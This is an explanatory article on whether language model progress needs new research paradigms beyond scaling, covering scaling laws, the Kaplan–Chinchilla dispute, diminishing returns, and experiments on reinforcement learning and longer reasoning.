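# Whether language model progress requires new research paradigms beyond scaling

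## The question, and what would count as a new paradigm

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Since about 2019, developers have improved these models mainly by scaling, which means using more parameters, data or computation with broadly the same method. Some researchers expect scaling, with ordinary refinement, to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Others think progress will stall before that point unless researchers find a new paradigm, meaning a change of method rather than of scale.

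The dispute is harder to follow because people use its main terms to mean different things. A "new paradigm" may mean an extra round of training for the same network or a machine that works on other principles. "Progress" may mean a better coding assistant next year or a system that outperforms whole research institutes. Someone can consistently think that the coding assistant needs no new paradigm but the system that outperforms research institutes does.

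### How a language model learns and answers

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary of roughly fifty thousand to a few hundred thousand entries. A common word such as "house" is usually one token, while a rare word may split into three or four. The network then uses the tokens so far to calculate each vocabulary entry's probability of coming next.

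Training starts from random parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. The training program feeds in a stretch of real text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that in fact came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The measure of error is the loss. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed, it is

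L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

with the sum running over every position t. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 every time would have a loss of zero. One that always gave it one chance in four would have a loss of log 4, about 1.39. Real text never allows zero, since a sentence can usually go on in several ways. This first and broadest stage is pretraining. It needs no human labelling, because the text itself contains the answers, and that is a large part of why it could grow to trillions of tokens.

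After pretraining, a model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers add reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less probable. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first successful chatbots of 2022, people compare answers, and a second model learns from their preferences how to score answers. Other tasks have a definite check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. RL adjusts the same parameters as pretraining, but the model learns from text it produced itself.

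Answering also takes computation, called inference compute. The model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again for the next, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one. A model that writes out its intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, uses more computation before it reaches a final answer. Developers can also use more by running many attempts and keeping the best. The parameters normally stay fixed during inference, so whatever the model works out in one conversation is lost afterwards unless the surrounding software saves it as text and feeds it back in.

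### Grades of change

The smallest degree of change is scaling up the same recipe. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 a year later with 175 billion and far more training text. It barely changed the network design and kept the same training objective. Yet from a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 could pick up many tasks that GPT-2 had handled badly or not at all.

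A larger change adds a training stage to the same network. The clearest case is RL on tasks whose answers a program can check, which OpenAI used in 2024 to train its o1 model to produce long chains of thought. The method does not require a different network, and pretraining still comes first, but a developer who had only kept enlarging GPT-3 from 2020 onward would not have arrived at it.

The largest change replaces the design itself. Until 2017 most language systems used recurrent networks, mainly the long short-term memory network (LSTM). A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, so early details tend to fade and training has to proceed step by step. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, connects each position in the text directly to all the earlier ones and learns how much weight to give each. It also lets computers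 process every position of a training text at once, which made very large training runs practical. The objective of predicting the next token carried over from the old design. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander generalises from such cases that new paradigms have been useful because they let scaling continue once an old method had stopped turning extra computation into results.

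Authors draw the line between scaling and paradigm change in different places. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on training environments for AI agents, classifies test-time search as a paradigm shift, along with new architectures and world models (learned models of how an environment changes, used to predict the results of actions). Test-time search is a way of using inference compute. Genewein's *What comes after AGI?* (2026) also lists scaling and paradigm shifts as separate routes, but according to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of that essay, extra computation per query belongs to the scaling route.

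Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, uses "scaling" even more broadly. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, he told Patel about his hypothesis from 2017, which lists seven things that matter, including raw computation, the quantity and breadth of data, and an objective that keeps working as training grows. He gives next-token prediction and RL as examples of such objectives. People who call RL a new paradigm may therefore agree with Amodei, who calls it more scaling, on every fact about what the laboratories did.

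Scaling has always come with changes to the method. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given performance has fallen by a factor of about three a year, and perhaps six. It attributes this largely to many incremental changes adding up, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. A forecast of "no new paradigm" should include these small improvements, because without them it would assume much slower progress than LLMs have made so far.

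If an added stage counts as a new paradigm, the question is already partly answered, because developers changed the method more than once after GPT-3. It is still disputed whether the next steps need a different design.

### Progress towards what?

Useful yearly gains are the least demanding target. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of about a million (4¹⁰) in ten years, so computation that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000. The calculation doesn't depend on further breakthroughs in what the best models can do, but it does assume that both trends hold for a decade. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that much useful work may come to need larger, more expensive models, which would offset part of the saving.

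Human-level work is harder to define, because definitions of AGI differ so much. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, says an AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including those of the greatest, and so should be able to produce a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. He would also include control of a body. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes a test he proposes, in which an AI with only the knowledge available up to 1901 would have to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Sam Altman of OpenAI considers the term under-defined and would like people to agree that we have already passed AGI. A model could meet Altman's standard and fail Hassabis's even if both men agreed about what it can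 do, and a stricter definition strengthens the case that something is missing.

The highest target is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which Genewein and colleagues describe as more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. They give four routes to it, which can run in parallel: scaling, paradigm shifts, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. The highest target does not necessarily need the most radical change of method. Without any new design, a million copies of a human-level system running at high speed might outperform an organisation, though Genewein cautions in the Russian summary that scaling alone does not guarantee every ability that superintelligence would need. Hassabis uses "superintelligence" to mean something else, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions, which copies of a human-level mind would not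 obviously provide.

### The main positions

Amodei thinks scaling with ordinary refinement is enough. He told Patel that clever new methods do not matter very much compared with his seven factors. Hassabis thinks scaling helps, but that AGI probably needs "one or two more big breakthroughs" in areas such as memory and continual learning (lasting learning after the main training has ended). He expects large models to be a key component either way. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who left Meta to found a company that builds world models, considers LLMs useful but a dead end on the way to real intelligence. Alexander argues that the question matters little for forecasts, since a new paradigm might come soon and would probably take over from wherever LLMs stopped.

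Amodei is far from LeCun's position but closer to Hassabis's than the labels suggest, because Hassabis also sees plenty of room left in known techniques and says that scaling up "also involves innovation". Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, holds a view similar to Hassabis's. He called for a new learning paradigm in November 2025. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) records his later clarification that present methods would keep improving but something important would still be missing.

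Altman's position is less clear. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, quotes him as betting that a new architecture remains to be found, as big a gain over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs. Marcus takes this as a concession that AGI requires a new architecture. The quote doesn't establish that, because Altman could expect a better architecture and still believe that transformers can reach AGI.

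Someone can also believe that ideas are missing and still expect AGI soon. In January 2026, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. In April he was still naming continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. By October his estimate was two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. This gives Alexander some support. Amodei and LeCun also have money at stake, since Amodei sells scaled-up models and LeCun has raised a reported $1 billion for the alternative.

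### "It only predicts tokens"

Pretraining teaches an LLM to predict the next token, and the finished model still produces its output one token at a time. RL then favours attempts that succeed at a task over text that resembles what a human wrote, so the sceptics' frequent claim that an LLM only predicts the next token is incomplete for a model trained this way.

The larger problem is that an objective determines which results count as good, but not how the network reaches them. In addition, for example, there are about eight quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers, far more than the trillions of tokens in a training set. A network that correctly completes sums it has never seen cannot be looking them up, so it must have learned something that works as a procedure, though perhaps a patchy one. Amodei recalls a similar case from the early GPT models. Given a list of house prices and floor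 areas, the model continued the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression on figures it had never seen. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the magazine Transformer, grants that prediction is literally what the models do, but adds that doing it this well forced them to build complex representations of language.

Good prediction does not prove understanding, though. A network can lower its loss with shortcuts that work on common text but fail on unusual problems. Sutskever described this kind of failure in 2025, when he complained that a coding model would fix one bug, introduce another, and then bring back the first. The objective also affects which mistakes a model makes, since a false sentence can be very probable. We have to test a given network to find out what it has learned, because the slogan cannot answer that question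 for either side.

### Kinds of evidence

The available evidence is of several kinds, and each bears on only part of the question.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Training experiments | How loss or test scores change as developers add parameters, data, computation or RL, within the range they tried | Whether the trend holds beyond that range, or what a lower loss is worth in practical work |
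| Estimates of inputs | How long chips, power, data and money could keep growing | How much capability the extra inputs would buy |
| The record of released models | What present methods have achieved, and how fast | Which ingredient produced a gain, since companies change several at once and publish little |
| Proofs and measurements of hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) | Which errors follow from stated assumptions, and how often models make them in a given test | Whether a system outside those assumptions would err too, or whether the errors rule out useful work |
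| Trials of other designs | Whether an alternative does better on particular tasks, usually at small scale | Whether it would keep its lead at the size of the largest LLMs |
| Expert judgement | What informed people expect, and their reasons | Whether they are right; many have money or reputation at stake |

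## Training experiments: how error falls with size, data and computation

Much of the confidence in scaling comes from experiments in which researchers train many models of the same design at different sizes, measure the loss of each, and fit a curve to the results. Companies can use this curve, called a scaling law, to estimate the loss of a very large model before paying to train it. Two such studies, from 2020 and 2022, shaped how companies built large models for years, although their recommendations on how to spend a training budget conflicted.

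### The first scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the amount of text from 22 million to about 23 billion tokens. They also varied the depth and width of the networks and the amount of text processed at each training step.

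The loss followed a power law in parameters, data and computation alike, as long as neither of the other two held the model back. In a power law, multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the result by the same amount, wherever one starts. For the number of parameters N the law was

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a fitted constant. (N now stands for the size of the model, whereas in the earlier formula for loss it stood for the length of a text.) Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The exponent for data was 0.095. For computation spent in the best way it was 0.050, so halving the loss would take about a million times (2²⁰) as much computation.

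Kaplan and colleagues found that changing a transformer's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. Using a different design made a larger difference. LSTMs trained on the same text predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later ones. The finding that scale matters more than detail therefore applies to variations on the transformer, and the paper's LSTM results are a counterexample to extending it to all designs.

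Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curves bending, but they knew the curves must eventually flatten, because text is never fully predictable. Their laws also contradicted each other at large scale. As computation grew, their recipe added text so slowly that the loss predicted from computation eventually fell below the minimum predicted from the amount of text. The two predictions crossed at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that transformers might reach their best possible performance there. Google DeepMind's Gopher model of 2021 used about two-thirds of the computation at the crossing.

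### Chinchilla and the dispute over size

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.73 and the best amount of text as computation to the power 0.27. By this rule, a developer with a hundred times the computation should make the model 29 times as large but use only 3.5 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, about as many as the smaller GPT-3.

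In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to find how best to divide computation between model size and training text. In their most direct method, they chose nine amounts of computation and trained models of many sizes with each, giving smaller models more text so that every run used the same amount. At each amount, loss fell and then rose as models got larger, and the best size was the one with the lowest loss. They also traced the lowest loss reached at each level of computation across runs of different lengths, and fitted a formula to all the final losses. All three methods indicated that size and text should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of computation. With a hundred times the computation, the best model would be about ten times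 larger and trained on about ten times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests. However, this compares only one pair of large runs, and some of the gain may have come from Chinchilla's better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training.

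They blamed the disagreement partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and is usually lowered towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so measurements taken partway through a run understated how well a shorter run could do. Two later papers found that this was not the main cause. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the disagreement instead to Kaplan and colleagues' decision to leave embeddings out of their parameter counts. Embeddings are the table that turns each vocabulary entry into numbers the network can work with. The table is a negligible share of a large model, but it is half of a model with about ten million other parameters. When Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models as small as those in the older experiments and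 left out the embeddings, the exponent for model size came out at 0.74 to 0.78, close to the disputed 0.73.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older law on two datasets. They traced its disagreement with Chinchilla to the computation used by the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and optimiser settings that should have changed with model size. After they corrected these, their results agreed closely with Chinchilla. The two explanations overlap because the last layer's computation also depends on vocabulary size.

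A bookkeeping choice that only mattered in tiny models led some very expensive training runs in the wrong direction for about two years. It also seems to have produced the supposed limit for transformers at a trillion parameters, which was mostly a consequence of giving large models too little text. If text grows as the square root of computation, the older law for data implies that error falls with computation at an exponent of about 0.048. That is almost the same as the 0.050 in the law for computation, so the two lines barely approach each other.

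Developers have since gone far past Chinchilla's well-known rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what the rule recommends. This doesn't contradict Chinchilla's scaling law, which minimises only the computation used in training. A smaller model costs less to run, so a company with many users can save money overall by training it for longer than the rule suggests.

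### What a hundred times more computation buys

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their losses is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so multiplying both N and D by ten multiplies the computation by a hundred.

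Starting from Chinchilla itself, the formula gives these values (rounded):

| Computation | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Both penalties | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| × 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.81 |
| × 10,000 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 1.75 |

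Increasing computation a hundredfold halves the part of the loss that training can reduce, but lowers the total loss by only about 6%. A total loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 14.4%. A loss of 1.81 corresponds to 16.3%, and the floor of 1.69, which no amount of training could get below, corresponds to 18.5%.

The value of that floor is less certain than its published precision implies. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of dots in one of the original charts, refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. One of the lead Chinchilla researchers later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. Rounding β to 0.28 had also made the fit worse. The old constants implied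 an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20, which the other two methods supported. The new constants bring the formula into line with those methods.

With the corrected constants, the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.89 and its reducible part from 0.157 to 0.069. The total still falls by only a few percent, but the reducible part starts about a third smaller than under the old constants. The new floor of 1.817 is slightly above the 1.814 that the old constants forecast after a hundredfold increase, so under the new constants no amount of scaling would reach the old forecast. However, the new floor has a standard error of 0.03, which is large compared with the predicted improvements. Estimates of how much further the loss can fall depend heavily on this floor, which no one can measure directly. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey by Li, Kudugunta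 and Zettlemoyer (2025), found similar problems across scaling studies, whose conclusions can change with the choice of equation, the training set-up or the fitting method.

### Why a law can hold while returns shrink

The second hundredfold increase in computation in the table reduces loss by half as much as the first and uses a hundred times as much computation. The improvement per unit of computation is therefore about 200 times smaller, even though every point lies exactly on the curve. A laboratory can truthfully report that its scaling law still holds, and an investor can reasonably decline to fund the next step. Asking whether scaling "has hit a wall" conflates whether the law still holds with whether the next step is worth funding.

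Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, draws a pessimistic conclusion from this arithmetic. According to a LessWrong reader's paraphrase in *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, he argues that the laws show such poor returns that progress will stall fairly soon unless the next models speed up AI research or someone finds a new way to scale. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion also depends on the premise that small reductions in loss matter little. Kaplan and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt this. Adding random tokens to every text would raise every model's loss equally and make each improvement a smaller fraction of the total, without making any model less capable. They thought the distance from the floor was a more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in it might improve quality a lot.

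The slope of the curve may not be fixed either, although researchers have generally assumed that a better design lowers the whole curve without making it steeper. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report a steeper curve for transformers that they made deeper partway through training, by adding further passes through the middle of the network. At 10²⁰ operations, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much computation as the growing model to reach the same loss, and at 1.2 × 10²¹ operations it needed 1.8 times as much. They project a ratio of 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations, which is thousands of times beyond their largest run. Even if that projection holds, the reduction is modest next to the hundredfold increases in the table. But the result makes it harder to treat the fitted exponents as fixed properties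 of language, because a fairly small change to the training method can alter them.

### From loss to ability

A lower loss is useful to users only if it improves performance on real tasks, and Kaplan and colleagues left open whether it would. The Chinchilla comparison suggests that it does on average, but predicting the score on a particular task is much harder.

Part of the difficulty comes from how tests are scored. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and a single wrong step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 12% of attempts, and at 97% it completes the task in 54%. A researcher who measured only finished tasks would see the ability appear rather suddenly, even though accuracy on each step had improved steadily.

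That can't account for every irregular result. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task scores change with pretraining loss. After suitable rescaling, a straight line fitted the results closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. Some of the remaining cases may still involve improvement, because a sudden jump in ability doesn't fit a straight line either. In others, larger models do worse. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this literature, also mentions U-shaped trends and concludes that choosing the metric carefully removes only some of the irregularity.

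The same review describes more encouraging work from 2025 by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. They found that loss did correspond to ability, even across different network designs and ways of splitting text into tokens, provided that the pretraining data stayed the same. Companies change their data from one model to the next, so a model with a lower loss than a competitor's is not necessarily more capable.

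Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, studied the loss on individual tokens as well as the average. They carried out more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens, and in their most detailed analysis they tracked individual tokens in a fixed set of test passages. A token's loss typically stayed high, dropped sharply over a short stretch of training, then levelled off. When they repeated training from different random starting points, the drop for a given token came at about the same time, so it was not just noise. Many tokens had an early drop, and progressively fewer had a late one. Added together, these drops reproduced the smooth power law.

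On this account, diminishing returns mean that the model has fewer and fewer patterns left to learn late in training. Those patterns could be rare and unimportant, or a difficult proof could depend on them, but the average loss gives every token the same weight. The study supports the idea that abrupt progress can underlie a smooth curve, but it doesn't show which abilities will come next, because learning a token is a much smaller step than learning a skill. Wang and colleagues used the pattern to make the loss fall 11% faster, by giving more weight to texts whose tokens were about to become learnable.

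In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) related pretraining computation directly to test scores rather than to loss. They collected about 5,000 existing evaluations and added more than 2,000 of their own, mostly of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceeded on each of six tests. These models had been trained further after pretraining, through methods such as RL or practice in following instructions. The estimated scores followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of computation, rising and then flattening.

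They tested the curves by fitting them to older models and checking them against newer ones. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the expected share. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, however, newer models kept scoring above the curve. Since the comparison holds pretraining computation fixed, better data or later training stages must have raised the scores, unless the models had already seen the questions. Zhang and colleagues checked for such exposure on another mathematics test, AIME 2025, and found no clear evidence that it had inflated leading models' scores.

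The pattern also fits their comparison of models before and after the later stages of training. On a test of broad knowledge, models that had only been pretrained already scored near the best attainable. On mathematics and following instructions, they scored far below it, and models with more pretraining computation quite often scored lower than models with less. Pretraining scale seems to determine much of what a model knows, while its performance in mathematics depends heavily on later training. If an added training stage counts as a new paradigm, then one made a large difference in mathematics. The evidence is observational, though, and comes mostly from open-weight models, so a flat stretch in a curve shows the best scores developers had achieved by then. A better training recipe could exceed them.

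### Training on the same text again

The Chinchilla formula assumes a steady supply of new text. The Chinchilla paper estimates that the best training run for a model of 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens. That much usable text may not exist, but developers can also reuse what they have. One complete pass through a dataset is called an epoch. Chinchilla was trained mostly on new text, but for about 3.4 epochs on Wikipedia.

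Repeating training text can cause overfitting, in which a model gets better at predicting that text but worse at predicting new text. Kaplan and colleagues studied this by training models on fixed portions of their dataset and stopping when the loss on unseen text no longer fell. A model eight times larger needed only about five times as much text to avoid a penalty from overfitting. This rule did not hold when they cut the dataset to about 20 million tokens, because the models overfitted almost immediately.

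Muennighoff and colleagues extended the scaling formula to repeated text in 2023. Chen and colleagues describe their version as one in which a repeated token still helps, but less than a new one, so each further epoch on the same dataset adds less.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2026), Kim and colleagues studied how loss changes when the amount of text is fixed but computation keeps growing. They showed that larger models, which overfit more easily, need stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages the model from memorising its text. Developers have to retune this setting at every model size. An experimenter who enlarged the model without doing so could mistake the effects of poor tuning for a hard limit on what a model can learn from the data.

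Chen and colleagues ran their own version of the experiment, training models for ten epochs on 100 million tokens of web text. Some of the models were looped, which means they passed the text through the same block of layers several times. This adds steps of calculation without adding parameters that could memorise the data. They tried between one and twelve loops. The best number of loops rose with the computation budget, and the extra loops reduced overfitting. Looped models matched the best loss of a standard transformer with carefully tuned weight decay, using 2.2 times less computation.

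So extra computation can still help when text is scarce, at least at this size. But the dataset was 14,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, and methods that help small models have often lost their advantage in larger ones.

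## Experiments with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

A shortage of text limits RL less than pretraining, because the model generates its own training examples. Developers still need problems and a way to check the answers. Computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, and most published experiments come from those two fields.

### How RL with checkable answers works

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. At each training step, the model writes 16 solutions to each of 48 mathematics problems. A solution can run to about 14,000 tokens, most of them for working. A program gives each solution a reward of +1 if its final answer matches the known one and −1 if it doesn't, regardless of the working. The program then subtracts the average reward of the 16 solutions to the same problem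 to get the solution's advantage. Training makes a solution's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average reward is −0.5, so each right solution has an advantage of +1.5 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. If 12 are right, the average is +0.5, and each right solution has an advantage of only +0.5. A right solution therefore changes the model more when right solutions are rare. Developers usually also rescale the advantages and limit how much one batch can change the model.

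If all 16 solutions fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this excludes the problems that would extend the model's abilities. The model also learns nothing from a problem it always solves, so in its plain form the method only works on problems that the model solves some of the time.

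RL also gets less information than pretraining from the same amount of computation, because pretraining has a correct answer for every token, while RL has one score for thousands of tokens. Ord estimates in the essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

After training, a model can still get more answers right by using more inference compute. A longer chain of thought lets it check its steps and start again if something looks wrong. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, OpenAI's o1 went from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times the inference compute, a gain of about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Ord considers this fairly typical for tests of reasoning.

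The model can also make many separate attempts. Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 47% in 64 attempts and 92% in 256. The user benefits only if something can identify the correct attempt. Unit tests can often do this for a program. For a mathematics problem without an answer key, software can choose the most common answer, but this fails when the correct answer is rare.

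### What the S-shaped curves predict

Khatri and colleagues wanted to forecast the results of RL in the way that scaling laws forecast the loss in pretraining. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and compared many variations of the training recipe. Every 100 steps they tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had held back from the training collection. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve as computation C grew:

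R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, which is close to the value for the paper's best recipe, the model has made 80% of its gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. Any further computation can add only the remaining 6%.

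Their largest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half, and the second half followed the prediction closely. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 64.5%, and the actual pass rate levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the first half predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

That ceiling is specific to one model trained on one set of problems with one recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling. A larger model surpassed the small one's performance with a sixth of the RL computation. The best recipe combined methods that other researchers had already published. A developer whose run has flattened can therefore try several known changes, none of which involves a new kind of network.

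The study's main limitation is that its test problems came from the same collection as its training problems. Scores on AIME rose too, but Khatri and colleagues did not try to predict performance on other kinds of work. Their largest run was also modest by industry standards. DeepSeek had used the same number of GPU-hours, on older chips, for the RL stage of R1-Zero, and that stage took less than 4% as much computation as the model's pretraining.

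### Does RL add abilities?

A higher pass rate could mean that a model solves new kinds of problem, or only that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Pass@k can help distinguish the two. For example, a model might solve each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts before RL. If after RL it solves seven of them in 90% of attempts and the other three never, its pass@1 rises from 5% to 63%, but its pass@128 falls from nearly 100% to 70%.

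Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models (models before RL) with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL versions solved more problems with one attempt at each (k = 1). When k reached the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics test with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version.

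Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's successes, so Yue and colleagues read the working behind the rarest ones. On a test of school mathematics, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of these at least one solution was properly reasoned. They concluded that current RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, in which one model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did widen that range.

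Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, came to a similar view using a different measurement. Yang compared twenty released RL models with the reasoning models they started from, and divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics tests. Even that may overstate RL's effect, because Yang checked 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, and only about five held up when resampled or read. But eighteen of the twenty models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not apply to the largest models.

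Experiments that give models some help with the hardest problems have had different results. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built puzzles from Manufactoria, an old browser game in which players design factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in it. A 4-billion-parameter model failed every puzzle in one family even with 128 attempts each, and ordinary RL did not improve it because every reward was zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Complete solutions began to appear, though at a rate below 1%. When the researchers switched back to all-or-nothing rewards, the success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

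Cai and colleagues used a teacher instead of partial credit. In each of three rounds, they selected about twenty problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on worked solutions to them, and then applied RL. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher presumably accounts for part of the gain, which would fit what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

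RL can also teach a model to combine skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 78% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 58% after RL on single problems. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a related effect in a model with a search tool. RL expanded the range of questions the model could solve when the result of one search determined the next, but it had no such effect in plain mathematics. The net gain on the search questions was only four problems, in a single 7-billion-parameter model.

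These findings conflict less than they seem to. Plain RL can only reinforce successes that the model already achieves occasionally, so it mostly improves reliability. With partial credit, a teacher or a suitable mixture of problems, RL can teach a model to do things the base model failed to do in hundreds of attempts. The claim that RL cannot add abilities is therefore too strong, though in the experiments that refute it, people had to design the training so that the model could get its first successes.

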